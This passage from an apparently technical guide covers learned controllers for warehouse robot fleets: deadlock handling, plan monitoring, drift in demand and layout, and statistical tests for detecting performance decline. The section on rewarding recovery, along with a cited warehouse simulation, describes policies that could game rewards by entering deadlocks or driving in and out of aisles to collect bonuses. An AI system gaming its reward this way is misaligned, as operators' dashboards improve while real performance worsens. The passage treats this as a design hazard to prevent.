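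Deadlock avoidance and recovery usually had similar throughput, but the strategy with less waiting varied with the layout and the number of vehicles. In one layout with 15-metre aisles, fleets of up to six vehicles waited less under avoidance, while larger fleets waited less under recovery. A site that adds robots may therefore need to change strategy to keep waiting low.

Recovery also made vehicles drive further. According to Müller's thesis, vehicles in the simulation recovered from hundreds of deadlocks in eight hours, with an average detour of about 20 metres each. At the vehicles' top speed of one metre per second, such a detour takes at least 20 seconds, and 300 such detours add six kilometres of driving and extra wear.

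Those hundreds of deadlocks are not comparable with a count from a live site that logs only robots that have stopped. In the simulation, a vehicle did not enter a single-lane section against oncoming traffic, so the software usually caught the conflict before any vehicle got stuck. A live site can also count such conflicts, but should record them as near misses and leave them out of the deadlock rate. Near misses are far more common than deadlocks, so a change in their number may show up sooner.

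A follow-up study in 2021, which the thesis summarises, added breakdowns to the simulated warehouse. It used five to ten vehicles, each available between 91% and 99% of the time, with average repair times between five minutes and two hours. Avoidance had the highest throughput across the breakdown scenarios. With the most reliable vehicles and five-minute repairs, it reached up to 120 transports an hour with seven vehicles, which prevention did not match even with ten. Recovery kept up when breakdowns were short and rare but fell behind when they were long and frequent, probably because a broken vehicle also blocks the detours that recovery relies on.

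### Rewarding recovery

Müller's warning about bonuses for escaping deadlocks rests on the thesis's two-robot case. The robot that has yet to make its request can take another path at once, or it can enter the deadlock and take the other path afterwards. Müller gives both routes a reward of zero. If engineers added a ten-point bonus for recovery, the robot would earn more by entering the deadlock and backing out than by avoiding it. The figures on a dashboard that displayed only "deadlocks resolved" would then improve as the policy got worse, so the operator should count every deadlock that begins.

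Jelibaghu, Eley and colleagues (2026), in *AGV Traffic Management*, guarded against a similar loophole in their simulation of a real high-bay warehouse. Its aisles are dead ends, so a vehicle that needs to enter an aisle can block one that needs to leave. To get empty vehicles out quickly, the researchers gave them 25 points for leaving an aisle. They also imposed a 50-point penalty for entering an aisle empty, because a vehicle could otherwise have collected points by repeatedly driving in and out without a load. Each such trip then lost a net 25 points, before counting the smaller rewards and penalties for individual moves. The fix suits a warehouse where vehicles only bring pallets in. Where they also fetch pallets, it would penalise useful trips, because a vehicle has to enter an aisle empty to collect a pallet.

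### Monitoring the plan before robots get stuck

Delays often build up well before anything stops completely. Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025), in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, track these delays while a fleet carries out a plan and use them to decide when replanning is worthwhile. Their method needs a planner that has already worked out every robot's route and the order in which robots pass through each shared spot.

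The software stores this plan as an action dependency graph. Each node is one move by one robot, and an arrow between two moves means the first must finish before the second can start. Some arrows connect successive moves of the same robot, and others connect moves of different robots. For example, if the plan sends robot A through a crossing before robot B, B cannot enter until A has left. The arrows in a valid plan never form a cycle, so delays cannot cause a deadlock as long as every delayed robot eventually moves again. A robot that breaks down permanently still holds up every robot that depends on it.

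The software uses the graph to predict when each move will start and finish:

$$\hat{t}_s(a) = \max_{a' \to a} \hat{t}_c(a'), \qquad \hat{t}_c(a) = \hat{t}_s(a) + \hat{t}_x(a)$$

The predicted start $\hat{t}_s(a)$ of move $a$ is the latest predicted finish among the moves it depends on. Its predicted finish $\hat{t}_c(a)$ is the predicted start plus the expected duration $\hat{t}_x(a)$. Whenever a robot reports a finished move, the software replaces the predicted finish with the real time and updates the predictions for every later move that depends on it.

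The decision to replan depends on how long robots will have to wait for one another, which Zahrádka and colleagues call slack. Suppose robot B is due to reach a crossing at second 10 and robot A to clear it at second 12, so the plan already has B waiting two seconds. Then a person blocks A for seven seconds. A will now clear the crossing at second 19, and B will wait nine seconds instead of two. Only the extra seven seconds count, because even the best plan includes some waiting. The software replans if the largest extra wait in the fleet exceeds a threshold, which was two seconds in the tests. If no robot had been waiting for A, the delay would not have triggered replanning, since A was already on its best route.

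The researchers tested the method in 1,300 simulated experiments, on four maps with 5 to 25 robots. In each one, an obstacle blocked a robot's path for seven seconds. The software replanned in about a third of the experiments, which removed an average of 27.37% of the delay the obstacle caused across the fleet. Replanning at a random moment after the obstacle appeared removed only 7.00%. In the other two-thirds, the software kept the original plan, and random replanning made little difference on average, so keeping the plan was usually sound. These averages exclude a few outliers.

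Finding a new plan took a median of 80 milliseconds but an average of 8.4 seconds, because a few searches took up to 90 seconds. In the simulator, robots finish their current move and then wait for the new plan, so a search that long could delay them far longer than the seven-second obstruction that triggered it. A live fleet would need a time limit on planning, after which the robots continue with the old plan. Planning time also rises rapidly with the number of robots, and large warehouses have hundreds. The researchers ran their system on seven real robots in a laboratory, but the measured savings all come from simulation.

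The method could work with a learned priority policy, because the graph requires only the order in which robots pass, however the software chose it. If a policy instead chooses each robot's next move as it goes along, there is no plan to monitor, and the operator has to rely on the search for cycles, the timers and the count of near misses.

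## How demand, layout and equipment changes affect a fixed policy

A fixed policy can perform worse over time because the warehouse around it changes. For example, a policy that rarely caused deadlocks in March may cause several a day in November. Drift is a lasting change in demand, layout, equipment or goals that makes live conditions differ from those in training.

### Three things that can change

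In the terms of reinforcement learning, drift changes at least one of the following:

- The distribution of states, $d(s)$, is how often the controller meets each situation $s$. During a sales peak, twelve robots may queue at a station where three used to. The floor and the robots work as before, but the policy spends much of its time in situations that were rare in training.
- The transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. A closed aisle changes them overnight, and ageing batteries change them slowly. A robot with 30% charge might complete a long trip 99 times in 100 when its battery is new, but only 90 times in 100 two years later.
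- The reward, $R(s, a)$, defines good performance. If the site starts to promise same-day delivery, completing a same-day order becomes worth more than completing any other.

Most real events change more than one of these. A closed aisle also pushes robots into neighbouring aisles, which makes crowded states more common. Strictly speaking, a sales peak changes the transition probabilities too, because new orders are part of what happens next. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If the policy was trained on too few busy days, engineers need to add more of them to the training. If the closed aisle is still open in the simulator, they need to correct the simulator, and if the goal has changed, they need to rewrite the reward.

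Changing the reward has no effect on a frozen policy, because the live controller doesn't use the reward to choose actions. If managers add a bonus for same-day orders, every decision stays the same until somebody retrains the policy. Throughput and mean lead time can look normal in the meantime, while same-day orders miss their lorries.

A policy can't respond to a change that its inputs leave out. If the inputs include each robot's charge but not the age of its battery, the policy treats an old robot and a new one at 30% charge identically. It sends both on a long trip, even though the old one is ten times as likely to stop on the way.

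### Where the changes come from

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed policies should never stop learning. They name four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside changes in how the environment behaves, changing goals, and novelty (situations that never arose in training).

The agent's own actions are the easiest of these to overlook. Behdin and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each match between a driver and a rider moves a car to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Similarly, a warehouse controller that releases orders too fast at nine o'clock has to work with full conveyors at ten.

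Storage decisions have slower effects. Suppose a policy has learned to return each tote to the free slot nearest the picking stations, and the site has 1,000 slots near them. Trips are short at first. But if 15 of the totes it stores there each day hold products that nobody will order for months, slow stock fills 600 of those slots after 40 days. Popular products must then be stored further away, so trips for them take longer even though neither demand nor the policy has changed. Training would not have included this problem if each run simulated a single day and began with a tidy stock layout. An operator can check for it by simulating the same day's orders twice, once from the current stock layout and once from the original one.

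Outside changes include daily and seasonal cycles, market shifts and wear. Behdin and colleagues illustrate wear with a toy simulation called Rusting Pendulum, in which a controller applies torque to a hinged rod to raise it and keep it upright while friction at the hinge increases over 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a frozen copy of the policy every 30,000 steps and compared the copies with the original, which kept learning. When friction stayed constant, the later copies did as well as the original. When friction increased, they got worse across 30 runs because they had never learned to apply the larger torques that a rusty hinge requires. However, the researchers chose how fast the rust built up, so the test can't be used to estimate how many months a warehouse policy would last.

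People can change the goals, for example through a new delivery promise or a lower limit on working pace. New situations can be ordinary, such as a new type of tote, or rare, such as a burst pipe that closes three aisles. Behdin and colleagues consider rare and very costly events especially dangerous because an agent may treat them as impossible.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

The timing of a change affects the response as much as its cause does. Sudden changes are often planned, such as removing a rack or adding a conveyor, so the operator can run the policy in an updated simulator before the work starts.

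Some changes happen too gradually to be tied to a date. If wear and a slowly changing product range reduce throughput by 0.5% a week, the loss reaches 23% in a year, even though each week looks much like the last. An operator who compares each week only with the previous one will miss the decline, and so needs a fixed baseline, such as the reference controller described earlier.

Seasonal changes recur, so a policy retrained on December data and released in January is prepared for conditions that have just ended. Permanently replacing the old policy would also discard one that suits most of the year. It is better to keep a policy for each season and switch between them, or to train one policy on data from every season. After a permanent change, it is better to replace the old policy and leave out old data that can mislead the new one. For example, data from before the site removed a rack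 would teach the policy about routes and storage slots that no longer exist.

A seasonal change can look just like a permanent one for the first few weeks. Records from the same weeks of earlier years are the best way to tell them apart, but a site that has been open for less than a year has none.

### Changes in package arrivals

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on changing demand, using a simulation of an Amazon sorting warehouse. Robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, the robots drop its surplus packages into a recirculation chute to be sorted again. Every five minutes, the policy allocates the chutes that have become free. It loses one point for each recirculating package and two points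 for each chute it assigns.

The simulated site had 187 chutes and 120 destinations. The researchers sorted four years of arrival data by week into 21 patterns, each with its own mix of destinations and times of day. They then trained an ordinary policy on Year 4 alone. It performed markedly worse on arrivals from Years 1 to 3, which were out-of-distribution, or unlike its training data.

The researchers' remedy was to train a second policy for the worst case. For each action the policy tries in training, the algorithm scores it by

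$$\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_g}\left[ r(s, a; X) \right]$$

where $g$ is one of the 21 patterns, $P_g$ is the probability distribution that describes it, and $X$ is a day's arrivals drawn from that distribution. An action therefore scores well only if it works under the least favourable pattern. Trying every pattern at every step took about 924 hours on a 64-processor cloud machine, so the researchers trained another network to predict which pattern would be worst.

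Liu and colleagues list the results for each pattern. The table averages them by year and shows the robust policy's improvement over the ordinary one:

| Arrivals from | Reduction in recirculation rate | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 94% | 27% |
| Year 2 | 87% | 5% |
| Year 3 | 84% | 7% |
| Year 4 | 62% | 3% |

The robust policy had its smallest advantage in Year 4, the year the ordinary policy had trained for. In two of that year's five patterns, it sorted 1.0% and 5.9% fewer packages than the ordinary policy. Robust training can therefore reduce throughput when conditions stay close to those of training. Over all 21 patterns, Liu and colleagues report an 80% reduction in the recirculation rate and a 5.62% gain in throughput, although the throughput results they list have a simple mean of 10.2%.

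They also trained a separate policy for each pattern. By their averages, these specialized policies raised throughput by 9.80% over the ordinary policy, compared with 5.62% for the robust one. Operators who can identify the current pattern might do better by switching between specialized policies, but the robust policy is safer when the next pattern is uncertain.

Part of the robust policy's advantage came from training on all 21 patterns, while the ordinary policy had trained only on those of Year 4. A smaller simulation, with 10 chutes and 20 destinations, trained both policies on the same nine patterns to remove this difference. The ordinary policy recirculated 2.16% of packages and the robust one 0.56%, close to the 0.53% that specialists achieved. Training for the worst case therefore helped even when both policies trained on the same patterns.

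All these tests kept the total number of packages per day constant. They show how a policy performs when the same volume arrives at different times or for different destinations. They do not cover the increase in volume that a sales peak usually also brings.

### More robots and new layouts

The most encouraging results on fleet size and layout come from Zheng and colleagues' MIT and Symbotic study. In their system, a learned policy ranks the robots and a conventional planner works out their routes. They simulated two maps, one resembling an Amazon fulfilment centre, with obstacles on 15.3% of the floor, and the other a Symbotic warehouse, with obstacles on 56.6% and narrow cross-aisles that jam easily. They trained a separate policy for each combination of map and fleet size (80, 100 or 120 robots).

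Throughput with the learned policy averaged 25% higher than with the same planner using random rankings. The gain ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on the map, the number of robots and how many rankings the planner could try. It was largest on the crowded Symbotic-style map. MIT's announcement also gives 25% as the gain over traditional algorithms, but the lead over the best conventional planner was smaller, at 7% to 13% in most settings. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map, a conventional planner beat the learned policy by 13%. When each method used its best fleet size and planning window, the learned policy's lead fell to 6% on the Amazon-style map and 4% on the Symbotic-style map.

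Zheng and colleagues then ran the policies trained with 120 robots on smaller and larger fleets, without retraining. On the Amazon-style map, total throughput kept rising with the learned rankings as they added robots, whereas with random rankings it eventually fell. A conventional planner was slightly better when there were few robots. On the Symbotic-style map, more robots reduced throughput under every method, but the learned rankings stayed ahead of random ones. The policy also still worked when the planner planned fewer or more steps ahead than in training.

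For the layout tests, the researchers made four variants of the Symbotic-style map: one with shorter aisles, one with longer aisles, one with the inbound and outbound docks swapped, and one with the two kinds of dock alternating around the edge. With 120 robots, the policy trained on the original map beat both random rankings and a conventional planner that searches for good rankings on all four variants. Its lead was largest with longer aisles and alternating docks, both of which make congestion worse. The policy therefore remained useful when the layout changed, but the researchers did not compare it with a policy retrained for each layout, so it is unclear how much retraining would have added.

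Much of this tolerance probably comes from how the work is divided between the policy and the planner. The policy's input is each robot's shortest path to its next goals, which the software calculates on the current map, so the input changes when the docks move. The planner also uses the new map, so even a poor ranking only causes delays.

Müller found less tolerance of change in policies that directly choose every robot's moves. He trained them in simulation with four robots, using two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and then added robots. An episode counted as a success if every robot reached its goal. In a warehouse with blocks of shelves, the PPO policy kept a high success rate with up to eight robots, twice the number used in training. The rate then declined, and the policy failed completely with more than 17. The two conventional planners he tested failed at smaller fleet sizes,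 one above eight robots and the other above 13.

New layouts were a bigger problem. Müller tested each policy for 1,000 episodes on each of four layouts: the block warehouse, a version of it with dead ends, a warehouse with slanted "fishbone" aisles, and a production site. The total amount of training was matched for each algorithm, so only its variety differed:

| Layouts used in training | Average success, PPO | Average success, IMPALA |
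|---|---|---|
| Production site only | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| Production site and fishbone warehouse | 57.9% | 61.9% |

Müller concludes that variety in the training layouts matters more than the amount of training. The kind of variety also matters. When he combined the production site with three small layouts designed to provoke deadlocks, PPO's average success fell to 9.7%.

The benefit of variety is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the fishbone warehouse was also one of the four test layouts. PPO's average rose by 23.6 percentage points, or a total of about 94 points across the four layouts. If training on the fishbone warehouse turned near-certain failure there into near-certain success, that would account for most of the rise, even if the policy improved little on layouts it had not seen. Müller also trained each policy only once, and another run with different random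 numbers might have given a different result.

*Scalable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Hyper Scale Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2024) offers better evidence that varied training conditions can help on unfamiliar maps. It describes a simulated task planner trained with varying numbers of robots, racks and free storage locations. The planner's results stayed fairly stable across nine test settings, most of them on maps not used in training. But another learned version of the planner did worse than a simple hand-written rule, so varied training conditions do not guarantee that a policy will transfer.

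A change in the mix of work can do more harm than a new layout. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI agents rewrote parts of a conventional robot planner to suit one simulated warehouse. This method differs from reinforcement learning but carries the same risk of fitting a controller too closely to one site. The rewritten planners kept 57% to 91% of their gain on another layout that also had aisles one robot wide. The researchers then made 80% of the work outbound, which sent most deliveries to eight station lanes. Some versions now beat the original planner by only 3% to 10%, and others performed 6% worse than it did. The rewrites mainly relieved jams in narrow aisles, but the bottleneck had moved to the stations.

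### When the inputs change size or meaning

The policies in these simulations coped best with moderate changes in fleet size and with rearrangements that kept the map the same size. Even a policy that tolerates both can fail when the building is expanded. Zheng and colleagues' network stores a learned list of numbers for each location on the map and looks up the list by the location's position. The researchers therefore kept the map the same size in all their layout tests and state that the policy cannot transfer to a map of another size without retraining.

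For example, suppose the software numbers a map's cells row by row from zero, with 50 cells in each row. Cell 160 is then in row 3, column 10. If the site adds one column, each row has 51 cells, and number 160 now refers to row 3, column 7. Almost every location after the first row gets a new number, so the policy applies what it learned about one place to another. The policy has no learned values for the new cell numbers at the end of the list.

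A change in the number of inputs is easy to notice, because many networks accept only a fixed number and the software stops with an error, but a change in what an input means can go unnoticed. If an update starts reporting waiting times in seconds instead of minutes, a three-minute wait reaches the policy as 180, and the controller may react as though the robot had been stuck for three hours. Liu and colleagues' network takes the number of each destination as an input, so if a site gives an old destination's number to a new one, the policy will assign chutes to the new destination as though it were the old one. The software connecting the warehouse system to the policy should therefore check units, ranges and identifiers after every update, and translate new numbers into the old ones where possible.

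Some networks can handle varying numbers of robots or locations because they apply the same calculation to each one and then combine the results. *Learning to Route Electric Trucks Under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) used a graph-based network of this kind to route simulated electric trucks. The researchers trained it with 100 trucks making three stops each, then tested it on smaller and larger fleets without retraining. On average it matched or beat a cautious conventional optimiser, and its lead was largest with 150 to 200 trucks making about five to seven stops. A warehouse policy built this way could accept extra robots without an error, but it would also give no warning that its decisions might be poor for a fleet far larger than any it had trained on. The operator should test the larger fleet in simulation before the new robots arrive.

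## Telling a real decline from ordinary variation

If a site that averages 1,200 orders an hour completes only 1,110 in one hour, the shortfall could be the first sign of drift or just a bad hour. Behdin and colleagues describe the usual practice with a fixed policy, in which human experts set a minimum level of performance and retrain the policy when performance falls below it. If an operator applies such a minimum to single hours, setting it high causes needless retraining, and setting it low lets real declines continue for weeks. Statistical tests do better because they combine evidence from many hours and let the operator choose an acceptable rate of false alarms.

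### The Shewhart chart

Every test compares current performance with a baseline from a period when the controller worked well. Throughput differs between ten on a Monday morning and three on a Sunday night for reasons unrelated to the policy, so each hour needs a baseline from the same weekday and shift, adjusted for demand as described earlier. Suppose the baseline for one hour has a mean $m$ of 1,200 orders an hour and a standard deviation $s$ of 60.

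The simplest test, the Shewhart chart, plots each hour's throughput against a limit three standard deviations below the mean, here 1,020. If ordinary hours follow a normal distribution, one falls below the limit by chance about every 741 hours, or once a month at a site that never closes. A blocked main aisle that halves throughput sets off the alarm within the hour. A lasting fall from 1,200 to 1,140 is much harder to detect. Only 2.3% of hours then fall below 1,020, so the alarm takes 44 hours on average.

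These figures depend on a good estimate of $s$. Half a year contains only 26 Monday mornings, and an estimate from 26 values is typically off by about 14%. If the estimate is 14% too low, the limit rises to 1,045 and false alarms come every 200 hours instead of every 741. Pooling hours that vary by similar amounts, such as all weekday mornings, reduces this error.

### Adding up small shortfalls

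The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive hours. For a fall in throughput, the operator calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{m - x_t}{s} - k\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the throughput in hour $t$ and $S_0$ is zero. The fraction is the hour's shortfall in standard deviations. Subtracting $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero in ordinary hours, and the maximum stops good hours from building up a credit that would hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

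With $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 5, eight hours might look like this:

| Hour | Orders | Shortfall in standard deviations | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,230 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,140 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1,110 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1,050 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1,110 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

No hour is below 1,020, so a Shewhart chart would raise no alarm, but the CUSUM crosses its threshold in hour 8. The CUSUM also helps to date the change. Bourazas's university lectures, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), place the start in the hour after the sum was last at zero, which here is hour 2. Average throughput since then is 1,123, which suggests a fall of 77. Estimates of the fall made this way tend to be too high, because an alarm is most likely when random variation has added to the real decline.

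The next table gives the average number of hours before each chart raises an alarm. The Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution, and the CUSUM figures come from SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999).

| Lasting fall in orders an hour | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | 931 |
| 30 | 161 | 38 |
| 60 | 44 | 10 |
| 120 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 180 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a fall of 60 four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large falls, so many operators run both, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes. Running both produces more false alarms than running either alone.

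The best $k$ is half the fall that the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. Bourazas cites a proof that no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a fall of that size faster on average. Raising $h$ slows detection but makes false alarms less frequent, and the reduction in false alarms is proportionally larger. According to SAS Institute's figures, raising $h$ from 5 to 6 increases the time to detect a 60-order fall from 10.4 hours to 12.4, while the time between false alarms grows from 931 hours to 2,553.

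Right after a repair or the release of a new policy, the operator can start the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. With this head start, detecting the same fall takes 6.35 hours on average, according to the textbook chapter. The time between false alarms drops by only 7.5%.

A CUSUM can also detect the slow decline of 0.5% a week that week-to-week comparisons miss. At a site that runs all day, it would usually raise an alarm within three weeks, when throughput is down by only about 18 orders an hour. This works only if the baseline $m$ stays fixed, because a rolling baseline would fall along with throughput.

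### Correlated hours

All these figures assume that hourly results are independent of one another once the operator has subtracted the baseline, which is rarely true in a warehouse. A jam at ten leaves a backlog and badly placed robots at eleven, and a missing picker affects every hour of the shift. Low results therefore come in runs, and a CUSUM adds them up as though each were independent evidence.

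Bourazas calculates how autocorrelation affects a CUSUM with $k$ = 0.5 and a threshold of 3.502, which should raise a false alarm every 200 observations on average. If half of each deviation from the mean carries over into the next observation, false alarms come every 38 observations. With hourly observations, that is about one every day and a half, and staff will soon ignore alarms that frequent.

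One correction is to forecast each hour from the one before and chart only the forecast errors, or residuals. If half of each hour's deviation from the average of 1,200 carries over to the next, an hour at 1,080 leads to a forecast of 1,140. If the next hour is actually 1,110, the chart shows a shortfall of 30 rather than 90. The residuals are roughly independent, so the standard tables apply again.

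This correction slows detection, because the forecasts partly adapt to a real decline. After a lasting fall of 60, the residuals are only 30 below zero on average, and their standard deviation is 52. The CUSUM with $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 5 then takes about 28 hours to detect the fall, instead of 10. The engineers should fit the forecasting model once, on a healthy period, for the same reason that $m$ has to stay fixed.

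A simpler correction is to chart averages over longer blocks, such as a day, since a night of low demand usually clears the backlog. The limits must come from the observed variation between days. Dividing the hourly standard deviation by the square root of 24 gives a standard deviation of 12 orders for the daily average, but the true figure with a carry-over of one half is about 21. With correct limits, a daily Shewhart chart detects the 60-order fall in about two days.

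The operator can also find the threshold by resampling, or bootstrapping. Software draws whole days at random from healthy records, joins them into an artificial month and runs the chart on it. After the software has repeated this thousands of times, the operator picks the threshold that the chart crosses in only 5% of the artificial months. Drawing whole days preserves the correlations within each day.

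The relationships between KPIs can also help distinguish a real decline from ordinary variation. The 2025 paper *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* describes this chart as perhaps the best-known method for monitoring several means at once. The chart combines several measurements into one number according to how they normally move together. For example, throughput and lead time usually move in opposite directions. Suppose their correlation is −0.8. If throughput is 1.5 standard deviations low and lead time is 1.5 high, the combined statistic is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If both are 1.5 low, as can happen when an aisle is blocked, the statistic is 22.5, which would almost never occur by chance.

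### Rare events

Deadlocks are too rare to chart hourly. Suppose a site normally has four a day and they occur independently, so the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. Nine or more will then occur by chance on about 2% of days, so an operator who investigates every such day will have a false alarm roughly every seven weeks.

The three-sigma rule works badly for such small counts. A daily Poisson count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so the upper limit would be 10. Counts above 10 occur about every 350 days, twice as often as they would under a normal distribution. The lower limit would be −2, and no count can fall below that, so the chart could never be used to confirm an improvement. Bourazas advises calculating limits from the exact Poisson probabilities when the mean is below about 10.

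The limit also has to scale with traffic. If transports double on peak days, eight deadlocks are normal even if the rate per transport hasn't changed, and a fixed limit of nine would raise an alarm on 41% of those days.

For a smaller but lasting increase, a CUSUM of counts works a little better than a daily limit. To detect a rise from four deadlocks a day to six, the operator adds each day's count to a running sum, subtracts five, resets any negative result to zero and investigates when the sum reaches six. This detects the rise in 5.8 days on average, with a false alarm about every 67 days. The daily limit of nine takes 6.5 days, with a false alarm every 47 days. Real deadlocks also come in clusters, so high counts will be more common than in these calculations unless the operator counts linked deadlocks as one event.

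### A test for falling rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) appears to present the first test for a decline in a trained, fixed policy's rewards that uses the correlations between those rewards. It divides operation into episodes, which are repeated runs of the same task. In a warehouse, an episode could be a day. Rewards can vary and correlate in any way within an episode, but the episodes must be independent of each other.

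A common method is to average the rewards over each episode and test whether the average has fallen. This gives a noisy part of the episode as much weight as a steady part. Greenberg and Mannor instead calculate

$$s(X) = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$$

where $X$ is the list of rewards, $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances in healthy episodes, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If the rewards are independent, the formula simply divides each one by its variance before adding them up.

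Suppose one hour's reward has a standard deviation of 20, another's has 100, and a fault reduces both rewards by 40. The plain sum falls by 80, which is easy to miss because its standard deviation is 102. The weighted sum falls by 2.04 standard deviations. The steady hour's reward alone falls by 2 standard deviations, so adding the noisy hour without weights makes the test worse. Greenberg and Mannor found the same effect in simulation, where some standard tests did better on the first tenth of an episode than on ten full episodes.

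They prove that when rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often than the weighted test. If rewards aren't normally distributed, the weighted test is still at least as good as the simple average over long periods. A second version handles declines that affect only part of an episode, and a third runs that version alongside two standard tests. The alarm threshold comes from resampling whole episodes, as with the artificial months above, and accounts for running several tests together and repeatedly.

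The experiments used three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. The researchers froze each policy, recorded 3,000 to 10,000 healthy episodes and then changed the simulation, for instance by increasing the penalty for movement. Each sequential test ran on 100 blocks of 30 or 50 episodes. False alarms occurred in close to the intended 5% of blocks. The new tests detected every increase in the movement penalty, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the simple average detected no change even when the penalty tripled.

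The weighted test failed when a longer pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the most heavily weighted ones. The combined version worked for every change the researchers tried, so it is the safer choice.

The test works on any signal that repeats in episodes, so an operator could run it on hourly throughput or waiting times and avoid relying on the reward. It is hard, though, to collect enough data from a period when the controller was working well. Greenberg and Mannor got reasonable results on the cheetah with 300 episodes, but if each episode is a day, that takes most of a year, during which a warehouse may change its layout and products. Mondays also differ from Sundays, and an overnight backlog affects the next day.

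### Later detectors

Much of the research since then uses change detection to restart or redirect learning rather than to warn the operator of a frozen policy. *DARLING* (2026), for example, restarts learning when its detectors find a change in rewards or transitions. To find such changes, it periodically probes the environment, taking some actions only to gain information, which operators of a busy site may not accept. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes systems that store a policy for each set of conditions and reuse it when those conditions return, like the seasonal policies discussed earlier.

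Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward monitoring in a simulation where one agent tells another which coloured landmark to move to. The agents were still learning, and after 20,000 episodes the researchers changed either the colours or the target. Their detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

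$$D = \sup_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

$F_A(x)$ and $F_B(x)$ are the shares of values in the older and newer samples, respectively, that are at most $x$. With the researchers' settings, $D$ had to exceed 0.92, so the ten newest values had to be almost completely separate from the older ones.

When applied to raw rewards, this method detected each change in only one of three runs. When applied to moving averages over eight episodes, it detected the change after 52 to 104 episodes on average, but it raised about 300 alarms before anything changed. Successive moving averages share seven of their eight values, so the correlation between them probably caused many of these alarms. The researchers' own version, which measures how sharply the moving average shifts, cut the early alarms to about ten but took about 250 episodes to detect the change. Some early alarms may also reflect the agents' learning,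 which would not occur with a frozen policy.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitor the relation between what a policy observes ($S$), what it does ($A$) and what happens next ($S'$):

$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is, and $MI$ is how much knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If worn wheels start to slip, the same command in the same place leads to more varied results, and $P$ falls. The calculation needs only logs of observations and actions.

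In 168 trials on the simulated cheetah, the researchers disturbed frozen policies in eight ways. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for a monitor of the reward, and its median delay was less than a quarter as long. However, the comparison favours the new method because it raises an alarm if any of four measures moves by three standard deviations, which gives it more chances to detect a disturbance but also to raise a false alarm. The reward monitor used a plain three-standard-deviation rule rather than Greenberg and Mannor's test, so the result does not show that the new method beats that test.

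### Changes in the inputs

An operator can also test the policy's inputs, such as queue lengths, trip distances and battery charge, for changes. Inputs are available immediately, whereas a poor decision takes time to affect a KPI. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare this week's trip distances with those from training. With an adaptive window, the operator doesn't have to choose which weeks to compare. The software keeps a growing window of recent values, repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part when their averages differ by more than chance would explain.

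Input tests can give early warning. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually degraded the visual target that a robot had to reach. Their detector raised an alert after 21 episodes, and by episode 30 the robot could no longer find the target. In a separate test without a shift, the false-alarm rate was 0.67%, within the guaranteed limit of 1%.

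But many input changes are harmless. With 20,000 transports in each of two weeks, a difference is significant at the 5% level in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when $D$ exceeds about 0.014. If the share of trips shorter than 40 metres rises from 50% one week to 52% the next, that is enough to trigger an alarm, even though the change probably has no effect on the policy. Testing many inputs also produces more false alarms. If 50 independent inputs are tested daily, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, there will be at least one false alarm on about two days in five.

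*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) repeats the argument that an effective model changes the world it acts on, so a shift in its inputs can be a sign of success. For example, a new priority policy that clears the crossings will encounter fewer queues than the old one did, and an input test will flag that as drift.

Performance can also fall while the inputs look normal. If a resurfaced floor makes robots brake earlier, the queues and distances may keep their usual distribution for a while even though every trip takes longer. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that, for prediction models, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes does more damage than changed inputs. Some changes affect neither inputs nor performance. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls a change dormant if the policy's behaviour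 and its results look the same as before. For example, a blocked aisle that the current policy never uses may cause trouble only when a retrained policy starts to use it.

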